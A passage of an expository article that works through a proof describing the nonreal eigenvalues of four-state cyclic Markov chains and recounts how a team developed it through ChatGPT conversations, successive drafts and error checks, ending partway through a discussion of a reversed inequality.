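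| 80°, 80°, 100°, 100° | 0.394, 0.394, 0.606, 0.606 | 0.88 |
| 80°, 80°, 80°, 120° | 0.394, 0.394, 0.394, 0.846 | 1.52 |
| 60°, 90°, 90°, 120° | 0.154, 0.5, 0.5, 0.846 | 1.67 |

The first row can be checked in the original product equation. With four holding probabilities of 0.5, the left side is (0.6i)⁴ = 0.1296 and the right side is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so the left side is too large by a factor of about 2.07, whose logarithm is 0.73. Giving the rooms unequal holding probabilities only widens the gap, as long as the angles still add up to 360°. So Ψ never reaches 0, and no 4-cycle matrix has this eigenvalue.

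The lower bound does not rule out 0.05 + 0.6i, because four right angles give Ψ = 4 log(0.6/0.95), or about −1.84, which is below 0. The point fails because Ψ never reaches 0.

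## How the proof fixes the curved boundary and fills the region

For a number λ = a + bi above the real axis with 0 ≤ a < 1, the values of Ψ fill an interval whose lowest value is 4 log(b/(1 − a)). If a + b ≤ 1, this lowest value is at most 0, so λ is an eigenvalue exactly when Ψ is at least 0 somewhere on P. The remaining step is to find how large Ψ can be.

Because F is convex, Ψ is lowest when the four angles are equal and tends to rise as they move apart. The way to make Ψ large is to make one angle as large as possible and the other three as small as possible, keeping the sum at 2π. Each angle must be at least m and less than M. If three angles equal m, the fourth is U = 2π − 3m. In the tight regime, where 3m + M is greater than 2π, U is less than M, so this list of angles belongs to P, and it gives the maximum. Otherwise U is at least M, so the list is not in P, and Ψ has no maximum.

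### When Ψ can grow without limit

If 3m + M ≤ 2π, then Ψ takes arbitrarily large values (Lemma 2 in the drafts that Verbeken and colleagues published).

To prove it, let one angle u approach M from below and give each of the other three an equal share of the rest, (2π − u)/3. Since u is less than M, this share is more than (2π − M)/3, which is at least m by assumption. As u approaches M, the share approaches (2π − M)/3, which is less than M because M is greater than π/2. So once u is close enough to M, all four angles are in the allowed range. (Some of the drafts give a faulty reason for this last step, but the lemma is true.)

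When an angle is close to M, the visitor almost never leaves that room. F(u) grows without limit as u approaches M, while the other three values of F stay finite, so Ψ also grows without limit.

For 0.2 + 0.6i, 3m + M is about 357.8°, just under a full turn. Ψ starts at 4 log(0.6/0.8), or about −1.15, and has no upper limit, so it passes through 0. The same is true of every point with 0 ≤ a < 1, a + b ≤ 1 and 3m + M ≤ 2π, so all these points are eigenvalues.

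### Majorization and the tight regime

In the tight regime, the proof uses Karamata's inequality to show that no other list of angles gives a larger Ψ than (U, m, m, m). This inequality compares sums of a convex function over two lists when one list is more unequal than the other.

Suppose four numbers must add up to 12 and none may be less than 2. The table shows some possible lists, each sorted from largest to smallest, with their running totals. The last column shows the sum after applying a convex function, the square, to each entry.

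| List | Largest | Two largest | Three largest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 48 |
| 5, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 42 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 38 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 36 |

One list majorizes another if both have the same total and, for every k, the sum of its first k numbers is at least as large as the other list's. The list (6, 2, 2, 2) majorizes every list that obeys the two rules. By Karamata's inequality, if a convex function is applied to every number in both lists and the results are added up, the majorizing list's sum is at least as large as the other's. If the function is strictly convex, the sums are equal only when the two lists contain the same numbers, perhaps in a different order.

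The step from (5, 3, 2, 2) to (6, 2, 2, 2) shows why. It takes 1 from the 3 and gives it to the 5. A convex function gets steeper to the right, so it gains more going from 5 to 6 than it loses going from 3 to 2. Jensen's inequality is the special case in which the more even list has four equal entries, as in the last row.

The angles obey rules of the same kind, with total 2π and lower limit m. Sort them so that v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ ≥ v₄. Each is at least m, so

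v₁ ≤ 2π − 3m = U,
v₁ + v₂ ≤ 2π − 2m = U + m,
v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≤ 2π − m = U + 2m.

The right-hand sides are the sums for (U, m, m, m), so this list majorizes every list in P. It is also in P, because m ≤ π/2 ≤ U, and U < M in the tight regime. By Karamata's inequality, the maximum of Ψ is therefore 3F(m) + F(U). Since F is strictly convex, Ψ reaches this maximum only at (U, m, m, m) and its rearrangements, as Lemma 3 states.

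Verbeken and Ginis later found the same maximum without majorization. Every list in P is a weighted average of the four arrangements of (U, m, m, m), just as (4, 4, 2, 2) is the average of (6, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 6, 2, 2). The value of a convex function at a weighted average of points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points. Ψ has the same value at all four arrangements, so it can't exceed that value anywhere else in P.

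### How the maximum produces G

An angle of m corresponds to a room with holding probability 0, where the arrow to λ starts at the origin and t is 1, so F(m) = log|λ|. An angle of U corresponds to a room with some holding probability α, so the list (U, m, m, m) describes a one-loop matrix. The optimization produces Ran and Teng's extremal family without assuming it.

To find F(U), one needs the sine and cotangent of 2π − 3m. The number λ³ has length |λ|³ and angle 3m, so its mirror image in the real axis has angle −3m, which is the same direction as U. Multiplying out gives

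λ³ = a(a² − 3b²) + b(3a² − b²)i.

In the mirror image the imaginary part changes sign. Therefore

sin U = b(b² − 3a²)/|λ|³ and cot U = a(a² − 3b²)/(b(b² − 3a²)).

The denominators cause no trouble. M is less than 180°, so in the tight regime 3m is more than 180° and m more than 60°, which makes b² greater than 3a². The formulas for the arrow's length and the moving probability now become

|λ − α| = b/sin U = |λ|³/(b² − 3a²),
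1 − α = b cot U + 1 − a = N/(b² − 3a²),

with

N = (1 − 4a)b² + a²(4a − 3).

F(U) is the logarithm of the first quantity divided by the second. The factor b² − 3a² cancels, which leaves log(|λ|³/N). Adding 3 log|λ| gives

max Ψ = log(|λ|⁶/N).

The maximum is therefore at least 0 exactly when |λ|⁶ is at least N. This doesn't look like a condition on G, but the whole proof turns on the identity

|λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|² · G(a, b).

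The final draft checks it by writing everything in terms of R = |λ|² = a² + b². Then |λ − 1|² = R + 1 − 2a and G = R² + (2a − 1)R + 4a². When these are multiplied, the terms with R² cancel, and the product is

R³ + (4a − 1)R + 4a² − 8a³.

Here R³ is |λ|⁶, and the rest is −N. Since λ is not 1, the factor |λ − 1|² is positive, so |λ|⁶ − N has the same sign as G. Given that a + b ≤ 1, Ψ can therefore reach 0 in the tight regime exactly when G ≥ 0.

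These points show the possible cases:

| λ | 3m + M | Lowest Ψ | Highest Ψ | Eigenvalue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5i | 270° | 0 | no limit | Yes, right boundary |
| 0.2 + 0.6i | 357.8° | −1.15 | no limit | Yes, interior |
| 0.18 + 0.65i | 365.2° | −0.93 | 0.75 | Yes, interior |
| 0.119 + 0.814i | 382.2° | −0.31 | 0 | Yes, left boundary |
| 0.05 + 0.6i | 403.4° | −1.838 | −1.775 | No |

On the left boundary G is 0, so the maximum of Ψ is 0. Only rearrangements of (U, m, m, m) reach this maximum, so an eigenvalue can lie on that curve only if at least three holding probabilities are 0.

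### The point 0.05 + 0.6i

The last row of the table proves that no 4-cycle matrix has the eigenvalue 0.05 + 0.6i. For this point, m is about 85.24° and M is about 147.72°, so the point is well inside the tight regime and U is about 104.29°. The minimum of Ψ is −1.838, at four right angles.

For the highest, |λ|² is 0.0025 + 0.36 = 0.3625, so |λ|⁶ is about 0.04763. N is 0.8 · 0.36 − 0.0025 · 2.8 = 0.281. The maximum is log(0.04763/0.281), or about −1.775. As a check on the identity, |λ|⁶ − N and |λ − 1|² · G = 1.2625 · (−0.18484) are both about −0.2334.

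For an eigenvalue, one trip around the ring must multiply an eigenvector's entry by 1. For every choice of holding probabilities whose angles add up to a full turn, the factor is between about 0.159 and 0.170, well below 1. It is smallest when all four rooms have holding probability 0.05, and largest when one room has about 0.203 and the other three have 0.

### Why G cannot be negative elsewhere

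The calculation so far proves G ≥ 0 only for eigenvalues in the tight regime. Outside that regime, every point with 0 ≤ a < 1 and a + b ≤ 1 is an eigenvalue, whatever the sign of G. If any of these points had a negative G, Ran and Teng's boundary would be wrong. Lemma 4 rules this out by showing that if b > 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and G ≤ 0, then 3m + M > 2π.

The proof first treats G as a quadratic polynomial in s = b²:

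G = s² + (2a² + 2a − 1)s + (a² + a)² + 2a².

Its discriminant is (1 + 2a)(1 − 6a). If a is greater than 1/6, the discriminant is negative and G is positive for every b. So G ≤ 0 requires a ≤ 1/6. At a = 1/6 there is exactly one such point above the real axis, with b = √11/6, and it is the rightmost point of the curve. (Vagenende and colleagues write a < 1/6 here, which omits this point, but the rest of their argument works for it as well.)

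When a = 0, m is 90° and M is 180° − arctan b, so 3m + M is 450° − arctan b, which is more than 360°.

For a > 0, b² must lie between the two roots of the quadratic, so it is at least as large as the smaller one,

s₋ = (1 − 2a − 2a² − √((1 + 2a)(1 − 6a)))/2.

The next step is to show that s₋ is greater than 3a². This is the same as

1 − 2a − 8a² > √((1 + 2a)(1 − 6a)).

For 0 < a ≤ 1/6 the left side is positive, so squaring both sides preserves the inequality. The left square exceeds the right by 32a³ + 64a⁴, which is positive. Hence b² > 3a², and m is more than 60°. (The form of G in terms of modulus and argument gives this immediately, because G is positive at every angle up to 60°.)

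Now the angles can be replaced by tangents. Write M = π − φ, where φ = arctan(b/(1 − a)). Then 3m + M > 2π means that 3m − π > φ. Both sides are between 0 and 90°, where the tangent increases, and subtracting π doesn't change a tangent. So the condition becomes

tan 3m > b/(1 − a).

The triple-angle formula turns the left side into b(b² − 3a²)/(a(3b² − a²)). Because all the factors are positive, dividing by b, multiplying out the denominators and collecting terms gives N > 0, with the same N as before. This makes sense because the moving probability that belongs to U is N/(b² − 3a²), and it is positive exactly when U is less than M.

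To prove N > 0, the drafts and the May paper compare two roots. For fixed a, N increases with b² because 1 − 4a is positive, and it is zero at

s₀ = a²(3 − 4a)/(1 − 4a).

Since b² is at least s₋, it is enough to show s₋ > s₀. Multiplying by the positive denominators and rearranging gives

1 − 6a + 16a³ > (1 − 4a)√((1 + 2a)(1 − 6a)).

The left side is positive and the right side is never negative, so squaring is safe again. The two squares are

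1 − 12a + 36a² + 32a³ − 192a⁴ + 256a⁶ and 1 − 12a + 36a² + 32a³ − 192a⁴.

They differ by 256a⁶, which is positive, so the lemma holds. The margin between s₋ and s₀ is small. At a = 0.1, s₋ is about 0.04359 and s₀ is about 0.04333.

The identity for |λ|⁶ − N offers a much shorter route to this last step, which neither the drafts nor the May paper takes. Rearranged, it reads

N = |λ|⁶ − |λ − 1|² · G.

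If G ≤ 0, the right side is at least |λ|⁶, which is positive. This proves N > 0 without s₀ or any sixth-degree expansion. The margin is narrow because on the curve itself G is 0 and N equals |λ|⁶, which is very small when λ is close to 0.

With Lemma 4, every nonreal eigenvalue satisfies G ≥ 0. This follows from the maximum of Ψ in the tight regime, and G is strictly positive outside it.

### How one-loop matrices trace the curve

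For an eigenvalue of a one-loop matrix, α = (λ⁴ − 1)/(λ³ − 1), and this fraction is real exactly when G = 0. The factorization appears here too. Working out the imaginary part of the fraction gives

Im α = b|λ − 1|² · G/|λ³ − 1|².

To show that every point of the curve from i to 0 occurs, one must also show that the real number α is a probability, specifically that it is at least 0 and less than 1.

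The first two drafts get this from the lemmas. If G = 0 at a point with b > 0 and 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, Lemma 4 puts it in the tight regime. The maximum of Ψ there is 0, and it occurs at (U, m, m, m). U is in [m, M), so it belongs to a holding probability in the permitted range, and the three angles of m give the other rooms holding probability 0. The required matrix therefore exists. Its one free number can be calculated directly as

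α = a − b cot U = 4a(b² − a²)/(b² − 3a²).

One can also start with the matrices and let α grow from 0 towards 1. The eigenvalue equation of a one-loop matrix factors as

(λ − 1)(λ³ + (1 − α)(λ² + λ + 1)) = 0.

The cubic factor is increasing on the real line, so it has exactly one real root. The other two roots are a nonreal pair, one of which is above the real axis. At α = 0 this root is i. In their paper on rings of any size, Verbeken and Ginis give a bound that, for four rooms, becomes |λ|³ ≤ 3(1 − α) for every eigenvalue λ other than 1, so the root approaches 0 as α approaches 1. In between, it moves continuously and stays on the curve. The curve has only one point at each angle between 60° and 90°, so the root must pass through all of it on the way from i to 0.

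### Filling the interior with the intermediate value theorem

It remains to prove the converse for the interior, that every point with b > 0, a ≥ 0, a + b < 1 and G > 0 is an eigenvalue. The drafts and the May paper prove this differently.

In the drafts, Ψ is negative at four right angles, because a + b is less than 1, and positive at some other list of four angles. Outside the tight regime, the positive value follows from Lemma 2. In the tight regime, G is positive, so |λ|⁶ exceeds N and the maximum of Ψ, log(|λ|⁶/N), is positive. By the intermediate value theorem, Ψ is 0 somewhere on the straight line between the two lists, and the angles there give four valid holding probabilities.

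For 0.2 + 0.6i, one can follow such a line by increasing the angle of room 1 and reducing the other three equally:

| Angle, room 1 | Angle, rooms 2–4 | Holding probability, room 1 | Holding probability, rooms 2–4 | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 90° | 0.200 | 0.200 | −1.15 |
| 120° | 80° | 0.546 | 0.094 | −0.77 |
| 130° | 76.67° | 0.703 | 0.058 | −0.30 |
| 133.71° | 75.43° | 0.774 | 0.044 | 0.00 |
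| 138° | 74° | 0.866 | 0.028 | 0.57 |
| 142° | 72.67° | 0.968 | 0.013 | 2.06 |

Ψ changes sign between 130° and 138°, and repeatedly halving that interval finds the chain in the fourth row to any accuracy.

### Filling the interior by slowing the chain down

The May paper starts from the left boundary and uses a simple way of slowing down a chain. Suppose that before every step of a chain with matrix A, the visitor tosses a biased coin. With probability l the step goes ahead as usual, and with probability 1 − l the visitor stays put. The new matrix is

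(1 − l)I + lA,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list of numbers unchanged. The new chain is still a 4-cycle chain. Each holding probability α becomes 1 − l + lα, which is less than 1 as long as l is positive.

If Av = μv, then v is also an eigenvector of the new matrix, with eigenvalue

1 − l + lμ.

This is the point a fraction l of the way from 1 to μ. As l falls from 1 towards 0, the eigenvalue moves in a straight line from μ towards 1, and each point on that line is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix. Since 1 is also an eigenvalue, the spectral region contains the whole segment from 1 to any of its points. Mathematicians call such a set star-convex with respect to 1. For example, the chain that never pauses has the eigenvalue i. Slowing it produces the chains with four equal holding probabilities and moves this eigenvalue along the right boundary.

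For any interior point λ, the ray from 1 through λ meets the left boundary at a point μ. A one-loop matrix has the eigenvalue μ, and slowing that matrix down by the right amount moves the eigenvalue to λ.

The May paper assumes that the ray meets the curve, which is easy to check. Beyond λ, the ray reaches the imaginary axis at height b/(1 − a), which is between 0 and 1, so G is negative there. G is positive at λ, so it is 0 somewhere between the two points. Verbeken and Ginis proved that each ray meets the curve only once, as part of their theorem for any number of states.

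The ray from 1 through 0.2 + 0.6i meets the curve at about 0.1631 + 0.6276i. The formula for α gives that point a one-loop matrix with α ≈ 0.7632. The point 0.2 + 0.6i lies a fraction l ≈ 0.9560 of the way from 1 to the curve along this ray. Three of the new holding probabilities are therefore 1 − l ≈ 0.0440, and the fourth is 0.0440 + 0.9560 · 0.7632 ≈ 0.774.

This is the same chain as in the table, because both methods keep three of the rooms equal. The product equation confirms this. The four arrows to λ have lengths of about 0.830, 0.620, 0.620 and 0.620, and the four moving probabilities are about 0.226, 0.956, 0.956 and 0.956. Each set has a product of about 0.198.

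The May paper's method is simpler and gives the matrix directly once the boundary point is known. It also makes Lemma 2 unnecessary, because the proof that G ≥ 0 is necessary uses only Lemmas 3 and 4, and the converse no longer uses Ψ. The paper still includes Lemma 2, and its introduction still outlines the drafts' argument for the converse. The drafts' argument better explains why the region has these two edges, since it shows that Ψ stops taking negative values at one and positive values at the other.

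Either method shows that every nonreal point of the region is an eigenvalue of some chain in which at least three rooms have the same holding probability. Other chains may have the same eigenvalue. For instance, a chain with holding probabilities 0, 0 and the two roots of x² − 0.9x + 0.1 = 0, about 0.770 and 0.130, also has the eigenvalue 0.2 + 0.6i exactly, since both sides of the product equation equal 0.2.

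## How the proof was produced in seven chats and four drafts

The team took a less direct route to the proof than the finished version, which moves fairly directly from eigenvalues to angles to the polynomial G. Verbeken first tried the problem on ChatGPT-5.1 (Thinking), but nobody saved those chats. When the team decided to document the work, they gave their opening prompts to ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking) and published the results as Transcripts 1 and 2. Transcripts 3–7 come from the later work on the proof itself. Since all seven threads used GPT-5.2, the documented work took place in the roughly ten weeks between the model's release in December 2025 and the February paper.

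Verbeken and colleagues published the threads as shared ChatGPT links and printed the four drafts, Versions A–D, in full. The table lists the threads and drafts in the order they were produced, as far as the descriptions allow.

| Item | Kind | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcript 1** | Planning (rerun) | Set up the problem, produced a roadmap for the proof and checked some algebra with ChatGPT's Python tool |
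| **Transcript 2** | Review (rerun) | Criticized the argument harshly and found a gap at the majorization step |
| **Version A** | Draft | First full attempt, in nine parts |
| **Transcript 3** | Review | Went through Version A and listed gaps in the handling of angles, in Lemma 2 and in the algebra |
| **Version B** | Draft | Version A with small changes, mainly to notation and cross-references |
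| **Transcript 4** | Drafting | The thread that corresponds to Version C |
| **Version C** | Draft | First essentially complete draft, in thirteen parts |
| **Transcript 5** | Review | Checked the signs and angles in Lemma 4 and confirmed the factorization that produces G |
| **Transcript 6** | Review | Read the proof in a fresh session and confirmed the trouble with the angles and Lemma 2 |
| **Transcript 7** | Rewriting | Restructured the proof into numbered steps |
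| **Version D** | Draft | Final version, from Transcript 7 |

The roadmap in Transcript 1 already has the two main ideas of the finished proof: translate the matrix into angles, then look for the extreme values of a sum.

### Two reconstructed chats

Transcript 1 records a rerun rather than the start of the project. The people who ran it had already worked on the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.1, and knew which opening had led to progress. The transcript doesn't show how many other openings failed or what GPT-5.1 answered. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so the same prompt to the same model could have produced a better or worse plan.

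The rerun supports the narrower claim that GPT-5.2, given the exact statement to prove and a pointer to the right method, could lay out a plan that the finished proof follows. Nobody can now repeat the test in ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI has retired the model from the service.

Transcript 2 is a reconstruction, so its number doesn't show when the team first noticed the gap it describes. The gap is in the claim that the list (U, m, m, m) majorizes every other list of angles in P. Versions A, B and C all assert this without checking all the running totals, and only Version D checks them one by one. A reader who mistook Transcript 2 for an original might also infer that the team had known about the gap from the start and left it open for three drafts.

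Transcripts 3–7 are better evidence of how the work went. Readers can open the threads, compare them with the drafts and look up each conversation's metadata using a link template in the paper. However, they can't tell from these seven threads how many others produced nothing useful.

Few mathematicians publish this much of their process. In *Discussion* (2025), a forum thread started by Kevin Buzzard, Terence Tao suggested that researchers who use AI should share their prompts and conversations as well as the final output. He had been working with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, and had found its intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the results. Others in the thread had doubts. Timothy Chow pointed out that ordinary papers leave out most failed attempts, and that recording everything can make an argument harder to follow.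 Niels Voss compared asking for every chat to asking for a mathematician's whole search history.

The Brussels record is a reasonable compromise between these positions. It contains a handful of threads, each with a stated purpose, alongside the drafts. Its main weakness is that nobody saved the chats that would best show where the ideas came from.

### Generate, referee, repair

Verbeken and colleagues describe their method as a loop of generating, refereeing and repairing. The model writes a draft, then a person or another session of the model reads it critically and lists the gaps they find. The team repairs each gap separately and puts the repair back into the draft.

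Lemma 2 (the case where Ψ has no upper limit) went through this loop, because Version A's proof of it had a faulty step. Transcript 3 listed the problem, and Transcript 6 confirmed it in a session that had not seen the earlier discussion. The repair restricts the argument to angles sufficiently close to M. (According to the paper's main text, Version B documents this repair, but Version B as printed repeats the old argument. The repair first appears in Version C.)

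The team relied on three practices to make the loop work. One was to give the same gap in the proof to several fresh sessions and compare the patches they proposed. Because a fresh session starts without the earlier conversation, its answer can't be influenced by a bad argument there. The team adopted a patch only if they could check it themselves.

Several sessions of one model are less independent than several referees, because they share their training and may share their mistakes. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University who works in higher category theory, reported in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that every model she had asked made the same subtle error about infinite-dimensional categories. Agreement among fresh sessions would have been weak evidence that the answer was right. So the rule that a person must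 be able to check the patch matters more than the number of patches.

The team also gave the draft to a fresh session and asked only for a list of gaps, repeating this until the answers were mostly noise. Some cutoff is necessary because a model told to find faults will usually find some, and after the real ones it will object to steps that are fine. It takes a mathematician to tell the two apart, and the proof may still be wrong when the model has no more useful objections.

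The remaining practice was to keep numbered versions of the draft and make the dependencies between steps explicit, because rewrites kept bringing back old errors. When a model rewrites a whole proof to fix one line, it also regenerates every other line, and any of them can change.

For the final version, Version D, the team borrowed a format from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's 1995 article *How to Write a Proof*. A proof in this format consists of numbered steps, each with a justification that names the earlier steps it uses. Version D follows the format mainly in its hardest parts. Its proof of Lemma 4 has seven steps. Step 3 establishes that b² is greater than 3a². Step 4 uses this to show that the tangent is increasing at the relevant angles, and Step 5 uses it to multiply out a fraction without reversing the inequality. Anyone who changes Step 3 can therefore see that Steps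 4 and 5 need rechecking.

### What the rewrites lost

The four drafts don't improve steadily. Version C gives the early steps in much more detail than Version A, including the full calculation that F is convex. But it shortens the proof of Lemma 4 to a paragraph in which the crucial inequality is justified by an unspecified "algebraic expansion". It also replaces the argument in Versions A and B that every point of the left boundary is an eigenvalue with a brief remark about continuity.

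Version D restores the algebra of Lemma 4 and adds much more. It slightly expands the continuity remark but does not restore the argument about the left boundary. It also omits Version C's convexity calculation, giving only the result with the words "as in the user's draft".

That phrase is left over from the chat. ChatGPT was revising a draft that the user had supplied, and it left out a calculation that it could point to there. The draft was evidently Version C, since Version D elsewhere refers to a formula "announced as (11.25) in the draft", and (11.25) is a label in Version C. The omission made sense in the conversation, but a reader of a final version would have to go back to the previous draft or redo the calculation.

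Lemma 2 also came out slightly worse in Version D, which gives a faulty reason for a detail that Version C had handled briefly and more or less correctly. None of this endangers the theorem, but it shows why the team wanted old versions at hand. Numbered steps don't prevent such regressions, though they make them easier to find when someone checks.

### What "vibe-proving" means

Verbeken and colleagues use "vibe-proving" to mean developing a theorem through sustained conversation with a language model rather than taking a proof from a single answer. They explain it by analogy with vibe coding, in which a programmer tells a model in ordinary language what a program should do, tries the result and asks for changes. They cite Sarkar and Drosos (2025), *Vibe coding*, for the analogy. That paper is a study of how people program this way, including how they debug the model's code, how experts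 use their expertise, and when people stop prompting and edit the code by hand.

The team stresses that the analogy with software breaks down at debugging. A program with a bad mistake will often crash or produce visibly wrong output, which gives some warning even to someone who never reads the code. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has to be read, and a reader can easily miss a false step because it looks much like a true one. In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl made the same point about the mathematical text of the best reasoning models: much of it is "pretty good and all of it looks good", but one small error can reverse the conclusion.

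Riehl had already used the term "vibe proving" in a Scientific American essay in August 2025, six months before the February paper, to describe a mathematical chat with a language model, like one you might have with a colleague. In her experience, the answers tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the research frontier. Verbeken and colleagues added a definition and a worked-out procedure that includes criticizing the model's argument, whereas in Riehl's examples someone asks a question and gets a plausible argument back.

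By September 2025 the phrase also had another meaning among users of Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Vibe Proving*, a thread on the Lean forum, West (2025) reported that GPT-5 had completed a proof by making small changes and reacting to Lean's error messages until there were none left. Participants first called this "vibe proofing". Eric Wieser thought that this sounded like protecting Lean against vibes and suggested "vibe proving", by analogy with vibe coding, as West had also just decided. Another participant, Rye Howard-Stone, objected to "vibes" because the word suggests that the user has no idea what the model is producing. He proposed "nanny-proving", which would suit the Brussels loop rather well.

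With vibe-proving in Lean, the contrast with software largely disappears. The proof is a kind of program, and if Lean accepts it, the user doesn't have to read it. The user still has to read the theorem, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. This came up on the same forum on 30 November 2025, when Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, shared the news that Harmonic's system Aristotle had proved an Erdős problem in Lean by itself. Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right.

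Both meanings of "vibe-proving" remained in use. In a May 2026 talk, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura, used "Vibe Proving" as the heading for the case of two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, who had used ChatGPT to write a Lean proof for an Erdős problem with a $1000 prize. Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), broadcast five weeks after the February paper, used the term more broadly for a general audience, to discuss AI's effect on mathematical discovery as a whole. Wu, Zhang and colleagues used a similar term, "vibe reasoning", in *Vibe Reasoning* for their work with several models on a hard olympiad problem.

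Riehl used "vibe proving" as a warning, and asked how mathematicians could defend their literature against it. She proposed that no AI-generated text should count as a proof unless it came with a formal version that a proof assistant had accepted and expert referees had vetted. The Brussels team did not attempt a formalization, so an AI-written draft like Version D would not qualify. In Buzzard's thread, Jason Rute raised the harder case of a person who fully understands a proof but got the idea from an AI. Riehl answered that much depends on how easy the argument is in retrospect. For a simple lemma, she thought a proof in ordinary language might satisfy everyone. The Brussels proof is much longer than that of a simple lemma, although its individual steps are elementary.

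### The team's advice to other mathematicians

Verbeken and colleagues end with five recommendations for people who want to work this way, and the case supports some of them better than others.

The team advises starting from scaffolding, meaning a problem with a precise target theorem and a recognizable method. They had both, since Ran and Teng had supplied the boundary and Dmitriev and Dynkin the angles. The finished proof stays within that classical framework. Their proof shows that the approach can work with scaffolding, but not that it fails without it, because they tried only this one problem, as they acknowledge.

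They next advise turning criticism into obligations. A person or a model can act more easily on a list of things to establish, such as the range of each variable, the convention for angles, the sign of both sides before squaring, and the behaviour at endpoints, than on "This seems wrong." The chat in Transcript 3 produced such a list for Version A, and the chat in Transcript 5 could then concentrate on Lemma 4. This advice is probably the most transferable of the five, since it would also help with a proof by a human author.

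The recommendation to search for patches in parallel has less published evidence. The team lists only one independent session, Transcript 6, which mostly confirmed problems already found in Transcript 3. That confirmation is useful, but it isn't a comparison of several patches. It would help to know how often the sessions disagreed and how often the best patch came from the third or fourth attempt.

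The team's fourth point is to control regressions by keeping every version and rechecking whatever depends on a changed step. The drafts support this advice. The argument about the left boundary disappeared after Version B, and a calculation is missing from Version D, but both are still available in the old versions.

Finally, they suggest leaving expansions and inequality checks to computer algebra systems or certified checkers, and saving human time for conceptual choices and boundary cases. By their account, the slow part was settling a few technical points, above all the chain of inequalities in Lemma 4 and the question of which endpoints are allowed, rather than getting the model to propose something. The advice comes partly from hindsight, since they did much of the checking by hand.

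Computer algebra could have done only part of the checking. It can confirm at once that two squared expressions in Lemma 4 differ by 256a⁶, but someone still has to check that squaring was allowed. A proof assistant would require a proof of that too, but formalizing the whole argument is a much bigger job. Tao had described a compromise in Buzzard's thread, in which a paper formalizes one intricate part in Lean and justifies the lemmas that part relies on in the traditional way. Lemma 4 would be a natural candidate, because eliminating the angles leaves only polynomial inequalities in a and b.

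## Errors in the drafts and how the proof was checked

The drafts contained a gap in the majorization step, a formula that gives the wrong angles, and a reversed inequality, and they omitted a good deal of algebra. None of these flaws made the theorem false, and each has a short repair. But some remained after reviews had found them, and a few are still in the May paper.

It is hard to tell who found each error first. Verbeken and colleagues list error detection among the human contributions, but they also describe Transcripts 2, 3, 5 and 6 as reviews in which ChatGPT produced the objections. Both can be true, since a person chose what to paste in, asked for a hostile reading and decided which objections were valid.

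### The majorization gap

In Transcript 2, when asked for a "hypercritical" review, ChatGPT objected to the claim that (U, m, m, m) gives the largest Ψ in the tight regime. Verbeken and colleagues call this gap fatal.

Versions A, B and C prove only that the largest angle is at most U and then assert majorization, which doesn't follow in general. For example, (6, 6, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 2, 2) both add up to 12 and have the same largest entry, but their squares add up to 72 and 48. Requiring every entry to be at least 2 excludes the first list. The angles have a similar lower limit, m, and Version D uses it to check each running total.

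The list (U, m, m, m) must also belong to P, so U has to be at least m as well as less than M. Version C concludes both from U < M. The missing half follows from m ≤ π/2, which holds because a is at least 0, and Version D adds this too. (For −0.1 + 0.1i, where m is 135°, U would be −45°.)

"Fatal" seems too strong a word for the gaps in the printed drafts, because the missing lines follow immediately from conditions the drafts already state. The word may fit the rougher argument that ChatGPT was reviewing in that thread.

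### The arctangent in the wrong quadrant

The slope of the arrow from a holding probability α to λ is b/(a − α), so it is tempting to write its angle as

u = arctan(b/(a − α)).

In the drafts' notation this is arctan(y/(x + t)), where y = b and x = a − 1. The tangent repeats every 180°, and the arctangent always returns the angle between −90° and 90°, so the result is 180° too small for an arrow that leans to the left.

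In the chain that has the eigenvalue 0.2 + 0.6i, room 1 has a holding probability of 0.774, so its arrow leans left by 0.574. The formula gives −46.29° where the angle is 133.71°, and the four angles then add up to 180° instead of 360°. Taken literally, the formula fails for every list of angles in P, because four angles that add up to 360° are either all 90°, where the formula divides by zero, or include one above 90°, where it gives the wrong value.

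The drafts use the arctangent of a fraction to show that the angle falls steadily as the moving probability t grows from 0 to 1. But the arctangent jumps up by 180° when t passes 1 − a, because the fraction jumps from minus infinity to plus infinity there. The cotangent has no such jump, and Verbeken and Ginis use it for this step in their September 2026 paper on rings of any size.

ChatGPT raised the matter in Transcript 3, and a fresh session raised it again in Transcript 6. Verbeken and colleagues place the error in Version A. But the printed Versions A and B correctly define the angle as the argument of z + t and recover t with the cotangent. The incorrect formula first appears in Version C, supposedly the first draft to deal with all such points, and remains in Version D. Perhaps the team had already corrected the printed Version A and a later rewrite reintroduced the error, but the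 published record doesn't show whether this happened.

Vagenende and colleagues repeat the formula in the May paper, where they use it to prove that angles and moving probabilities correspond one to one. They do correspond, because another formula on the same page, t = b cot u + 1 − a, falls steadily from 1 at u = m towards 0 as u approaches M. The rest of the proof uses only this correspondence, so the theorem still holds. Lemma 4 also contains an arctangent, in M = π − arctan(b/(1 − a)), but its denominator is positive and the formula includes the necessary correction.

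### The reversed inequality in Lemma 2

In the proof of Lemma 2, u₄ approaches M and the other three angles are equal, so u₁ = (2π − u₄)/3. To keep u₁ below M, Version A has

u₁ ≤ (2π − M)/3 ≤ M.

The first inequality is reversed. Since u₄ is less than M, 2π − u₄ is greater than 2π − M, so u₁ is greater than (2π − M)/3.

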